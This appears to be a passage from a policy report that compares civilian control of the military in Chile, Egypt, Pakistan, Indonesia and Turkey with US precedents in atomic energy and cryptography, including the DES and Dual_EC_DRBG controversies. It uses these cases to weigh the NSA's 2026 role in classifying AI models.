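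Chile returned to democracy in 1990, but no government sent Congress a bill to replace the secret law that funded the military from copper revenue until 2011, and that bill sat in the Senate from 2012 to 2018. Legislators won a vote to publish the law, and its text appeared in December 2016. The weekly *The Clinic* had also exposed a fraud in which army officers diverted copper money through irregular purchases. SIPRI put the amount at about $11 million between 2010 and 2014. Falling copper prices then made the levy harder for Codelco to bear. The left held Congress and the right held the presidency, and both wanted to repeal the law. Sherwood (2019), reporting the July vote for Reuters, quoted President Sebastián Piñera calling the old arrangement "absurd". The repeal became law that September.

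The levy is still in force, but the money now goes to the general budget. *Ajuste cíclico de los ingresos por cobre bruto*, a study from the government's budget office (González Rodríguez and Valdivieso Sastre, 2026), gives the rate as 10% until 2028, then 7.5%, 5% and 2.5%, and zero from 2032. Congress votes each year on how much goes into a new multi-year arms fund, the defence minister has to present an investment plan, and the Comptroller audits the results. SIPRI counts this as the end of off-budget funding but notes that the yearly contribution cannot fall below a historical average and that the decrees authorising purchases remain secret. Carrasco Astudillo adds that the fund's accounts are outside the budget law. Congress therefore knows roughly how much money it provides but much less about what the forces buy with it.

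It can also refuse. Each budget law from 2022 to 2025 let the treasury postpone payments that the 2019 law had promised to the new funds. Carrasco Astudillo thinks this is probably unconstitutional, because a one-year budget should not suspend a permanent law. He also worries about deterrence, though he grants that weapons projects still received money by other means. Whether or not the postponements are legal, elected politicians are again deciding how much to spend on arms, which the copper law had prevented.

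### Egypt: an army-owned economy

Egypt's officers went further than Chile's and acquired businesses. The National Service Projects Organisation, a Defence Ministry body, was founded in 1979 as peace with Israel left the army with fewer tasks. It now sells fuel, cement, pasta and bottled water. Other military bodies build roads and housing, and the armed forces have extensive rights over desert land. Military firms enjoy tax exemptions, and some can use conscripts as workers, so their costs are much lower than those of private competitors. The fullest account is Yezid Sayigh's *Owners of the Republic* (2019), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

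Outsiders can't tell how large the Egyptian military's economy is, and their estimates vary widely, because its firms don't publish full accounts. President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, a former defence minister who led the army's removal of an elected president in 2013, said in 2016 that it came to no more than 2% of national output. Some outsiders have suggested 40% or more. Neither figure should be treated as a measurement.

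Article 203 of Egypt's 2014 constitution limits parliament's scrutiny of the military budget. The armed forces' budget appears in the state budget as a single figure, and most members of parliament vote only on that total. A National Defence Council of ministers and commanders discusses the budget, joined for that item by the heads of two parliamentary committees.

In 2015 Sisi also gave himself the power to dismiss the heads of supposedly independent oversight bodies. In March 2016 he used it to dismiss the chief state auditor, Hisham Geneina, who had said publicly that corruption had cost the country 600 billion Egyptian pounds. Geneina's claim was about the whole state, not just the army, and the government disputed his calculation. But an auditor whom the president can dismiss over an embarrassing figure is unlikely to scrutinize the president's main supporters closely.

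Egypt has regained very little civilian control over its military, and nearly all of it through outside pressure. When the country ran short of foreign currency in 2022, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to lend it $3 billion, later raised to $8 billion. In return, the government promised to shrink the state's role in business and to have state firms, including military ones, send regular accounts to the finance ministry. Reporting to the ministry is some gain for civilian control, but the promise gives parliament nothing. Officials also announced in 2020 that they would offer investors stakes in the army's petrol-station and bottled-water companies, but neither sale had gone through by mid-2025. The IMF can withhold a payment, but it can't make commanders open their books, and it is more interested in competition and debt than in democracy.

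### Pakistan: businesses and a seat in economic policy

Pakistan's armed forces have a similar business empire, and civilian governments have also given them an official role in running the economy. The Fauji Foundation, which began in 1954 as a welfare trust for former servicemen, grew into a conglomerate that makes fertiliser, cement and breakfast cereal. The army, navy and air force later set up others. Working from incomplete records, Ayesha Siddiqa estimated in *Military Inc.* (2007) that the whole empire was worth up to $20 billion and that the military's share of heavy manufacturing was about a third. She also recounts that when parliament asked in 2005 about the Fauji Foundation's sale of a sugar mill at a suspiciously low price, the Defence Ministry declined to give it the details.

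The army gained a seat in policymaking later, in 2019, when Prime Minister Imran Khan put the army chief on a new National Development Council. In June 2023, with the country close to default, Khan's successor, Shehbaz Sharif, created the Special Investment Facilitation Council to attract foreign money into farming, mining, energy, information technology and defence production. The army chief sits on its top committee, and serving officers fill key staff posts. Supporters presented this as a guarantee to investors, who had seen many Pakistani governments fall and wanted a partner that would still be there in ten years. In August 2023 parliament gave the council a basis in law and protected its officials from legal action over decisions made in good faith.

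Elected politicians invited the army in because it had the permanence they lacked. No soldier had to threaten anyone, at least not in public. In the five-area scheme, this is a loss of civilian control over public policy, the area where most new democracies had done well.

The gains have been small, and some have not lasted. In 2008 a newly elected government gave parliament a breakdown of the defence budget, which legislators had seen only as a single line since 1965. In an assessment of corruption risks published in November 2025, the IMF criticised the investment council's untested accountability arrangements and asked for an annual report. That same month parliament amended the constitution to make the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, head of all the armed forces and to give him immunity from prosecution for life. The amendment passed legally, with the required two-thirds majority,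 and it reduced what future civilian governments and courts can do.

### Indonesia: officers in civilian posts

Under President Suharto, who lost power in 1998, the Indonesian army claimed a "dual function" of defending the country and helping to govern it. Serving officers ran provinces, ministries and state companies, and the armed forces had reserved seats in parliament, 100 of 500 at their peak. Because civilians lost control over appointments, they also lost much of their control over the rest of government.

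After Suharto's fall, mass protest and a divided, discredited officer corps gave reformers an opportunity. The government separated the police from the military, and the military lost its last reserved seats in 2004. A law passed that year limited serving officers to ten fields of civilian work, mostly connected with security, and required the army to give up its businesses. According to Human Rights Watch's *Indonesia* (2026), the law also made soldiers answerable to civilian courts for ordinary crimes, but only once parliament had passed a new law on military justice. Successive governments put off that second law for more than twenty years.

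In March 2025 Indonesia's parliament passed a revised military law that raised the number of civilian fields open to serving officers from ten to 14, according to *RUU TNI disetujui jadi undang undang*, a report from the state news agency Antara. Officers can serve in these fields only if a ministry or agency requests them, and they must still resign or retire to take any other civilian job. JURIST's *Indonesia expands military role in civilian affairs amid protests* (2025) lists the attorney general's office and the counterterrorism and maritime security agencies among the new fields. A list of posts in the draft law, published by the regional solidarity network APSN (2025), also includes state intelligence and the cybersecurity and encryption agency, but JURIST does not name either as an addition.

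Those who objected to the four extra fields were concerned about the direction of the change more than its size. Human Rights Watch's *Indonesia proposed military law amendments threaten rights* (2025), a joint statement with six Indonesian groups, warned before the vote that the changes would also weaken legal checks on abusive officials. The Strategist's *More unneeded officers, more military influence* pointed to a more mundane motive. Indonesia already has a growing number of senior officers without assignments, and the same law raised retirement ages, so the army has more people to place. Four-star generals can now serve until 63, and the president may extend that by two years, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with him.

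President Prabowo Subianto is a former special forces general. *Undang-Undang tentang Perubahan atas Undang-Undang Nomor 34 Tahun 2004*, the text that the House of Representatives (DPR) published, formally places the armed forces under the president whenever they deploy or use force. ABC News' *Why Indonesia's new military law is alarming pro-democracy activists and rights groups* reported that all eight parties in parliament supported the law in a unanimous vote. The opposition came from outside the government. The Jakarta Post's *Young Indonesians take fight for justice to Constitutional Court* (2026) describes a group of law students who were still on the bus to a protest in the capital when they heard that the bill had passed. They sued, arguing that the public had been excluded from the drafting, and in September 2025 the Constitutional Court dismissed their case because they lacked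 standing.

The army's civilian work has kept growing. ERA.id's *Ogah Militer di Ranah Sipil* (2026) reports campaigners' complaints about the army's part in a village cooperatives programme and about plans for 750 "territorial development" battalions over five years. The defence minister told legislators that one purpose of these battalions was to reduce crime, which is police work. The campaigners filed another lawsuit against the 2025 law in October 2025 and have a strong incentive to emphasise the worst, but the battalion plan and the minister's remark are specific enough to check. JPNN's *Militerisme Makin Menguat, MK Didesak Segera Memutus Perkara Uji Materi UU TNI* (2026) reports that the lawsuit was still awaiting a ruling in September 2026.

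In June 2026 Indonesia's parliament passed a similar law allowing police officers to serve in civilian government. The Constitutional Court had ruled the year before that officers must resign from the police to take such posts. A legislator who had worked on the law told Reuters that they need not resign because the administration needs their expertise, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesia Parliament amends law to allow police to serve in civilian government*.

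The courts have nevertheless produced the largest recent gain. On 15 October 2026 all nine constitutional judges held that the military justice law will become unconstitutional unless parliament amends it within two years to let civilian courts try soldiers for ordinary crimes. The Jakarta Post's *Ending impunity, for good* (2026), an editorial that also describes a "creeping remilitarization" of government, credits the ruling to two women from North Sumatra whose relatives had died in incidents involving soldiers. In one case, a military court had imposed a ten-month sentence for the killing. Parliament still has to write the new law, and JPNN's *Putusan MK Momentum untuk Mereformasi Peradilan Militer* (2026) shows that campaigners were already arguing in December over what it should contain.

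### Turkey: from the generals' council to the president

Turkish officers influenced the government through the National Security Council, which a new constitution created after a coup in 1960. There, commanders met the president and senior ministers. Formally, the council only advised. The 1982 constitution, which followed another coup, required the cabinet to give the council's decisions "priority consideration". The council's secretary general was always a senior officer, with a large staff and powers to follow up on those decisions. On 28 February 1997, the commanders used a council meeting to present Prime Minister Necmettin Erbakan, an Islamist, with a list of measures against religious influence in public life. He signed it and resigned that June. Turks often call this the "postmodern coup" because the army removed a government without taking over any buildings.

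Turkey's reforms over the next decade were faster than Chile's. The European Union made Turkey a candidate for membership in 1999 and treated the council as an obstacle. Constitutional changes in 2001 added civilian members to the council and reduced its decisions to recommendations. Laws passed in 2003 stripped its secretariat of executive powers and allowed civilians to lead it, and the first civilian head started in 2004. Parliament also gave state auditors more access to military property. Outside pressure worked because the governing party, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's AKP, already wanted these changes. The party had roots in the movement that the generals had forced out in 1997, and the EU's conditions gave it a respectable reason to act.

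From 2008, prosecutors put hundreds of officers on trial for alleged coup plots. Courts later threw out the main convictions after experts found that digital evidence was fake. The trials removed many officers whom the government distrusted, so civilian control was improving by Desch's test of who prevails in a dispute, but partly through an abuse of the courts.

After part of the army attempted a coup in July 2016, Turkey's government put the service commanders under the defence ministry, closed the military schools and dismissed thousands of officers. In April 2017, under a state of emergency, voters approved an executive presidency by 51.4% to 48.6%. The new system took effect in 2018 and abolished the office of prime minister and parliament's power to remove ministers by a vote of no confidence. By then, President Erdoğan had also brought the national intelligence service and the defence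 procurement agency under the presidency. Part of Turkey's military funding still comes from outside the ordinary budget, and SIPRI lists Turkey among the countries that rely on such revenue systematically.

Turkish generals probably have less independent political power today than at any time since 1960, but parliament, the courts and the press are also less able to question what the security services do. Twenty years of reform moved authority from officers to civilians, and most of it then went to the president.

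### How far the comparison with AI holds

The armies of all five countries had taken power or brought down a government. Politicians there often conceded money and offices to keep the soldiers quiet; SIPRI notes that governments have used off-budget funding to secure the armed forces' political support. Nothing similar applies to the NSA. President Trump dismissed its director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025, and Haugh left the post. An American president who gives the agency power over AI models does so because he wants to or because he thinks nobody else can do the work, so the bargaining explanations that fit Chile in 1990 or Pakistan throughout its history explain little here.

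American security agencies also have no business empires. They have no copper levy or cement works, and they depend on money that Congress appropriates, even where the details are secret. The closer match is Chile after 2019, where legislators vote on a total and see little of what it buys. A possible exception is free access to unreleased models. If developers gave an agency this access, it would receive something valuable that no appropriations committee had considered. This would be minor compared with the copper law, but it would also remove a resource from the annual budget debate.

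Influence through committees and appointments carries over to AI more easily, since neither needs a threat of force. Under Executive Order 14409, civilian officials advise and a serving general decides which models count as covered, a reversal of the old Turkish arrangement in which officers advised and ministers nominally decided. In the five-area scheme, government classification of a commercial product looks more like public policy than defence, and public policy is where new democracies had found it easiest to keep officers out. The president assigned the task and can take it back, so under Croissant and Kuehn's definition this would probably still count as delegation by civilians rather than a loss of control. It would become a loss of control if presidents found in practice that they could not overrule the general's technical judgement.

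The argument from expertise is the easiest to apply in different settings. Indonesian legislators used it for the police, Pakistani ministers used a version of it for the investment council, and American officials use it for the NSA. It is often true, but Kenkel and Jenne (2025), in *Binding militaries to democratic concepts*, a study of Brazil and Chile, give a reason for caution unrelated to coups. They argue that when civilians defer to the military on security policy, threat assessments get worse and the military becomes less effective. If they are right, a government that leaves the judgement of AI risks to one agency may get poorer judgements as well as less accountable ones. Civilian expertise in military affairs is scarce in both countries, whereas much of the expertise in AI is in companies and universities, so a government has a better chance of finding a second opinion on AI.

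Of these cases, Turkey after 2016 is closest to the American concern, because its security agencies obey an elected president and few others can check them. Leaders elsewhere have secured similar obedience through promotions. The Loop's *Marching to the populist drum* describes how Thaksin Shinawatra, as prime minister of Thailand, promoted former classmates and relatives in the armed forces, and how Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela promoted thousands of officers for personal loyalty. An American president could do the same in a model-testing office with far fewer appointments, since the office may have only dozens of staff. But Turkey's president also relied on emergency powers, mass dismissals and a rewritten constitution. American courts and Congress still have powers that the Turkish parliament gave up, whether or not they use them.

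The cases differ most in how easily a later government can undo an arrangement. Chile's copper levy was set by statute, guaranteed a minimum payment and had three armed services depending on it, and it will end only after 42 years of democracy. Indonesia's promise of civilian trials for soldiers waited 22 years for a second law that nobody was obliged to pass. The NSA's role in classifying models dates from June 2026 and rests on an executive order, so a president could end it by revoking the order. That would no longer be enough if Congress wrote the role into law, or if it funded a permanent testing staff at the NSA but not at the Commerce Department's unit.

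## What happened with atomic energy and cryptography

Congress has twice passed laws to put civilians in charge of a technology that security agencies wanted to run. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved nuclear research and bomb-making from the Army to a civilian commission. The Computer Security Act of 1987 put the agency now called NIST in charge of setting security standards for most government computers, after the NSA had begun to take over that job. NIST now houses CAISI, so NIST's dealings with the NSA over encryption are probably the closest precedent for the present arrangement. In both fields, the security agencies later regained some of the control they had lost.

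### The fight over the atomic bill

In October 1945 the Army still ran the whole American nuclear programme. The War Department had drafted a peacetime bill, known as May-Johnson after its sponsors in Congress. It would have created a commission of military and civilian experts with power over every form of atomic energy, and serving officers could have held the top posts. According to Garisto's *December 1945*, anyone who broke its secrecy rules would have risked ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, testified for the bill alongside the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. They argued that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, found the bill acceptable, with some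 misgivings.

Many scientists at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories opposed the bill. The Nuclear Museum says the Chicago group recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, who objected that the bill would make the government the judge of how best to do research. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking Army security rules to force a showdown, and that their protests flooded the House Military Affairs Committee until it began to overhaul the bill.

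President Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a substitute bill in December. Groves opposed it. According to Atomic Archive, his objections included weak security provisions, too small a role for the military, and civilian custody of the bombs.

News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada then changed the mood in Washington. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board that could have reviewed almost anything the new commission did. After more public protest, he limited its remit to military applications. The scientists had won civilian control of atomic energy but lost the argument over secrecy. May-Johnson had set a maximum penalty of ten years in prison for disclosing secrets, while McMahon's bill, as passed, allowed a death sentence for someone who disclosed atomic secrets intending to injure the United States.

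### What the 1946 Act set up

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb) and nearly all the plants that made it. It could make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. A General Advisory Committee of nine civilians gave the commission scientific advice.

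A Military Liaison Committee represented the armed forces, and the commission had to consult it on anything the committee's members thought related to military applications. The members had no veto, but they could complain to the secretaries of war and the navy. Either secretary could then take the dispute to the president, so an elected civilian would make the final decision on serious disagreements.

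Congress established a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission. Every bill on the subject went to this committee. It could subpoena witnesses and hire its own experts. The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", which gave it a stronger legal right to information than most congressional committees have had.

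The Act also reversed the usual rule that information stays open until an official restricts it. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material for power, except what the commission decided was safe to publish. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in a Physics World review, points out that this wording allowed officials to treat weapons information as "born secret", no matter who produced it or where. A physicist with no clearance could in principle create a state secret by having an idea. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, traces the practice to the Manhattan Project, where officials gave little thought to the principles of classification until they wanted to release something.

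The rule had its main court test in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and no access to restricted data. A federal judge blocked the article for about six months, but others published much the same information and the government dropped the case. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether something Morland could work out for himself had really been a secret. No higher court ruled on the question, and the definition remains law. A similar rule for AI would cover an engineer's idea for training a model before any official had seen it.

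### How civilian the commission was

The armed forces wanted the bombs back almost at once. On 21 July 1948, about a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked Truman for custody of the whole stockpile. According to Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Forrestal argued that split custody could cause fatal confusion in a surprise attack and that troops needed to handle a weapon before they used it. He also argued that the military could disperse the bombs for faster delivery and that its experience would improve later designs. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, replied that the decision was about national policy more than technical readiness. Truman told the group that "this isn't a military weapon", because it was used to kill women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused the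 request.

Truman defended the refusal in a public statement on 24 July, saying that research, development and custody all belonged to the civil authorities (Truman Library). By Desch's test of who prevails in a dispute, civilian control was strong. But most of what historians know about the fifteen-minute meeting comes from Lilienthal, who won the dispute and plainly enjoyed winning. His notes, held by the National Security Archive, also show how much the decision depended on Truman's feelings about the bomb.

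The notes also record a complaint by Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, that 98% of all atomic energy money was going to weapons. Royall said this in the heat of an argument, so the figure may not be exact, but if it is even roughly right, the civilian commission was mainly an arms manufacturer. The Act required a military officer to head the commission's Division of Military Application. In its first report to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) described arrangements to keep functions "essentially military in character" under military jurisdiction. *Atomic Shield*, the official history by Hewlett and Duncan, quotes a 1948 letter in which the physicist Louis Ridenour accused the commission of being afraid to displease conservatives in Congress or the armed forces.

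Scientists also had influence. Richard Hewlett, the commission's former chief historian, thought the General Advisory Committee was the most powerful body in the early years, according to a document in the ICAAD collection. But the committee lost its most important argument. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, its members advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, as did McMahon, who by then chaired the Joint Committee and lobbied hard for the weapon. Truman sided with them in January 1950. Civilian control worked, because an elected president made the decision after hearing both sides. Oversight was much weaker, and the public learned of the debate partly because Senator Edwin Johnson, of the May-Johnson bill, let it slip on television.

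The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had plenty of information but rarely used it to restrain the programme, because many of its members wanted more bombs and reactors. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, largely because the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

The Atomic Energy Commission misused secrecy even though it was a civilian agency. In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood, an Army officer working there, ordered staff to classify documents about human experiments if releasing the documents might hurt public opinion or lead to lawsuits. His memorandum became public only in the 1990s.

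Civilian custody of the bombs lasted about a decade. Truman let the Air Force have a few complete weapons in 1951, during the Korean War. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the military gained custody of nearly every weapon from Eisenhower's presidency onward. A policy paper that Truman tacitly approved in September 1948 reserved the decision to use atomic weapons to the president. That rule, which is not in the Act, outlasted civilian custody, so officers holding the bombs still needed the president's authority, direct or delegated, to use them.

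### Secrecy orders on private inventors

Outside the nuclear field, defence agencies could impose secrecy on private inventions through the patent system. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 required the Patent Office to forbid disclosure whenever an agency head thought it would be "detrimental to the national security". The House Committee on Government Operations found in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. Inventors had a right to compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders its patent board had requested.

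Congress had passed the law for the emergency Truman declared in December 1950, and it let orders stay in force without review until six months after the emergency ended. As a result, existing orders needed no renewal until March 1979. There were 6,149 orders in 1958, and for the next twenty years the number stayed between 4,100 and 5,100.

Publicity sometimes got government restrictions lifted when the courts had not. In 1978 the inventors of a cheap voice scrambler received a secrecy order and took their story to the press. Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that the government withdrew the order that October and that the NSA said the danger was "less severe than originally perceived". The NSA was already under suspicion over a much more important piece of civilian cryptography.

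### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked the public for a method of encrypting the government's unclassified data, but few people responded. After a second request in 1974, IBM submitted a cipher, and the bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate it. The result, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), took effect in 1977 and soon protected bank transfers as well as government files.

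Critics suspected that the NSA had weakened the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and one of their complaints was that its key was too short. A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a string of binary digits, or bits. Someone who knows the method but not the key can try every possible key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each bit removed halves the search. IBM had wanted 64 bits, which would have allowed 2⁶⁴ ÷ 2⁵⁶ = 2⁸ = 256 times as many keys as the 56 bits DES used. An NSA internal history, declassified decades later, records that the agency had asked for 48 bits and that 56 was a compromise.

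The cost of searching 2⁵⁶ keys was in dispute. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) reviews a workshop at which officials estimated 17,000 years on their existing machines. Most participants thought that $10 to $12 million would buy a special machine able to do it in somewhere between six months and ten years. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. For that machine, key length would have made the following difference:

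| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | Under 6 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 day |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 256 days |

The Senate committee found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had indirectly helped develop the S-boxes, the tables that do much of the scrambling. It also concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design and that IBM had made all the relevant decisions. These findings are compatible, though the committee was generous to the NSA in dividing responsibility. It kept its full study classified, so readers had to take the conclusions on trust.

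The S-boxes worried critics more than the key, because a hidden flaw there could have given the NSA a shortcut for breaking the cipher. IBM would not disclose all of its design criteria. At a second workshop, in 1977, the company said the NSA's tests had revealed sensitive information, which the agency had asked it to keep secret.

In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which studies how small differences between messages spread through a cipher. It worked well on several ciphers similar to the Data Encryption Standard (DES) but surprisingly badly on DES itself. Don Coppersmith, one of DES's designers at IBM, explained in 1994 that his team had known about the attack since 1974 and had built the cipher's S-boxes (substitution tables) to resist it. IBM had said nothing because the NSA feared that publishing the design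 criteria would reveal the technique.

This is the strongest evidence in the NSA's favour. An agency that wanted only to eavesdrop could have let a weaker design through, but the public received a standard hardened against an attack that few people knew about. It is still unclear how much of the credit belongs to the NSA and how much to IBM. The agency also recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds, which would have been odd if it believed any capable enemy could break the cipher. Similarly, in 1995 the NSA made a small, unexplained change to a standard for fingerprinting files, and academic researchers later found the weakness that the change had fixed.

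The short key was still a weakness. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted had expected DES to be safe for at least five to ten years, which was a fair forecast. The government kept DES as a standard until 2005. For the 17 years before Coppersmith's explanation, outsiders could not tell whether the secrecy protected a strength or a trapdoor.

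The committee also investigated claims that the NSA had pressed the National Science Foundation not to fund research on cryptography. It found no such pressure, but the foundation saw no other competent cryptographers in government and had agreed to let the NSA review some grant proposals. For lack of a second source of expertise, the committee then recommended a larger role for an agency it was responsible for overseeing in Congress, suggesting that the NSA and the foundation discuss making the NSA part of the foundation's regular peer review.

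### The Computer Security Act and the 1989 memorandum

President Reagan widened the NSA's role in 1984 with a directive that put it in charge of protecting sensitive but unclassified government information as well as secrets. Officials then visited companies that ran commercial databases to ask who was using them. Jack Brooks, the Texas congressman whose committee had written the 1980 report on secrecy orders, led the opposition. The Computer Security Act, which Congress passed in 1987 and Reagan signed in January 1988, made the Bureau of Standards responsible for setting standards for unclassified federal systems. The bureau would draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate, and the NSA kept responsibility for classified systems.

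Only 14 months later, NIST signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the NSA a role in its work again. The memorandum set up a working group with three members from each agency, which had to review proposed security techniques before NIST disclosed them to the public. If the group disagreed, either agency could appeal to the two cabinet secretaries and eventually the president, and NIST could not act in the meantime. The 1946 Act had given the Military Liaison Committee a similar right of appeal, but NIST was a small civilian agency facing the Pentagon, and delay alone could defeat it. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1994 that the memorandum appeared to give the NSA much more authority than Congress had intended in the Computer Security Act.

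No general had overruled anyone. NIST's managers signed voluntarily, because their agency had far fewer cryptographers than the NSA and needed its help. In 1991 NIST proposed a standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and was slow to admit that the NSA had designed it. The details came out through a Freedom of Information lawsuit. Companies and academics complained that the 512-bit keys were too short, and NIST raised the limit to 1,024. (Keys of this kind have more structure than a DES key, so their lengths are not comparable.)

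### The Clipper chip and export controls

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip for encrypting telephone calls. The NSA had designed it and kept its cipher secret. Each chip had its own key, which the government would hold in two halves, one at NIST and the other at the Treasury. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves and listen in.

The Clipper proposal was less sinister than its reputation. Its 80-bit keys were nearly 17 million times harder to search than those of DES, so it would have protected the public from everyone except the government. Officials also reasonably worried that strong encryption would defeat lawful wiretaps. But users had to trust the escrow agents and a cipher they could not examine, and almost all the public comments NIST received were hostile.

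Then Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the access system. A chip would decrypt a call only if it came with a data field that let police identify the right key. The receiving chip checked this field with a 16-bit checksum, so someone trying random fields would need about 2¹⁶ = 65,536 attempts to find a fake that passed, which took less than an hour. A user could then use the NSA's cipher without letting police decrypt the calls. AT&T sold few Clipper telephones, mostly to the government, and foreign customers had no reason to buy a device whose keys the US government held.

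For a time, the government had more success with export controls, which treated encryption software as a munition. In the early 1990s American companies could generally export mass-market products only with keys of about 40 bits, which were 65,536 times easier to search than DES keys. In 1995 a French student broke one such key in eight days using spare computers. Software firms did not want to maintain a weak foreign version of every product and warned that customers would buy from foreign rivals.

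Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after officials told him he needed an arms licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour, two to one, that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained speech before publication. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling as a precedent. The government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000, before any rehearing. Later that year a different appeals court also held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that source code is protected expression. Another plaintiff, Philip Karn, had lost at trial over a disk containing code that anyone could legally export in a printed book. The courts never settled the question, but the cases put pressure on the government, as did a bill to loosen the rules that more than half the House had signed on to by 2000.

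NIST chose the replacement for DES very differently, through an open international competition. It published the 15 candidates and invited everyone to attack them. The winner, designed by two Belgian cryptographers, became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. This openness did not reduce the quality of the standard. The NSA advised that all five finalists were secure enough for unclassified data, and in 2003 it approved the winner for secret and top secret information.

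### The flawed random-number standard

NIST's independence did not last. Encryption keys are made from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can reconstruct the keys. In 2006 NIST approved four ways of generating random numbers, including the NSA's Dual_EC_DRBG. It was slow, and cryptographers had already criticised it.

Its weakness takes only a little algebra to describe. The generator holds a secret number *s* and uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. At each step it outputs most of the point *sQ* and uses *sP* to make its next secret. Suppose somebody knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. Multiplying the output by *d* then gives

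*d* × (*sQ*) = *s* × (*dQ*) = *sP*,

which yields the next secret, and with it everything the generator will produce afterwards. The output omits 16 bits, so the attacker has to test at most 65,536 possibilities. Working out *d* from *P* and *Q* is practically impossible, but whoever picked the points could have started from *d*. The NSA had supplied both points without showing how it chose them.

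Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson explained this publicly in 2007, but NIST left the generator in the standard for another six years. It changed course only in September 2013, after newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to insert weaknesses into encryption standards and had taken control of writing this one. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

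NIST dropped the generator in April 2014. Nobody outside the NSA can prove that the agency kept *d*, but the circumstantial evidence is strong. Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's director of research, wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to withdraw its support after researchers found the potential trapdoor was regrettable, but he did not admit that the trapdoor was deliberate. The episode damaged the NSA's defensive mission. In 2015 Juniper, a maker of network equipment, found that an intruder had replaced *Q* in its products, apparently to give somebody else the same access.

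A panel of outside experts reviewed NIST's conduct in 2014 and found that it had relied too heavily on the NSA. The panel wanted NIST to hire more cryptographers, document who contributed what, and be able to assess the NSA's advice "and reject it when warranted", but it did not recommend cutting ties. This kind of independence demands more than the 1987 Act had provided, since NIST already had the legal right to refuse the NSA's advice.

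### Why cryptography opened up more than atomic energy

Commercial demand explains much of the difference. In 1946 the government owned the fissionable material and was almost the only customer for it, so no company lost sales when officials classified a discovery. By the 1990s banks, software firms and foreign buyers wanted encryption they could trust, and firms had money to spend on lobbying against the controls. Developing encryption also didn't require anything like a uranium plant, so a graduate student could write a cipher and send it abroad.

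Independent expertise mattered as much. In the 1970s the National Science Foundation could find competent government cryptographers only at the NSA, but twenty years later universities and companies could test an official design themselves. They still needed a published design or a working device to test, and someone with authority who would listen. Shumow and Ferguson had the design in 2007, but NIST did not act on what they found until classified documents were leaked.

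Officials in such disputes often say that critics would agree with them if they knew the secrets. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, tested this claim in its 1996 report on cryptography policy. Thirteen of the sixteen members of its committee had clearances and received classified briefings. The committee concluded that the classified material was not essential to the main policy questions and that the public could debate those questions reasonably without it.

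Frontier AI, like cryptography, has private developers, foreign customers and many outside experts. Its most capable systems also need expensive facilities that a few organisations own, as atomic energy does. Critics of DES could check the length of its key, but outside experts have nothing comparable to check in the NSA's classified benchmark.

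## What the presidential directives of 2026 assign to security agencies

The NSA's classified benchmark gets its authority from an executive order, a presidential instruction that binds executive branch officials as long as it complies with the Constitution and federal statutes. An executive order cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. A national security memorandum has much the same force, but the White House does not have to publish it.

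Most of what the public knows about the agencies' formal role in AI comes from three directives from June 2026 and an announcement from October. These texts are good evidence of who may decide something and whom that person must consult, but poor evidence of what officials do in practice. An official can satisfy a duty to consult with one phone call, and a deadline doesn't show that anyone met it.

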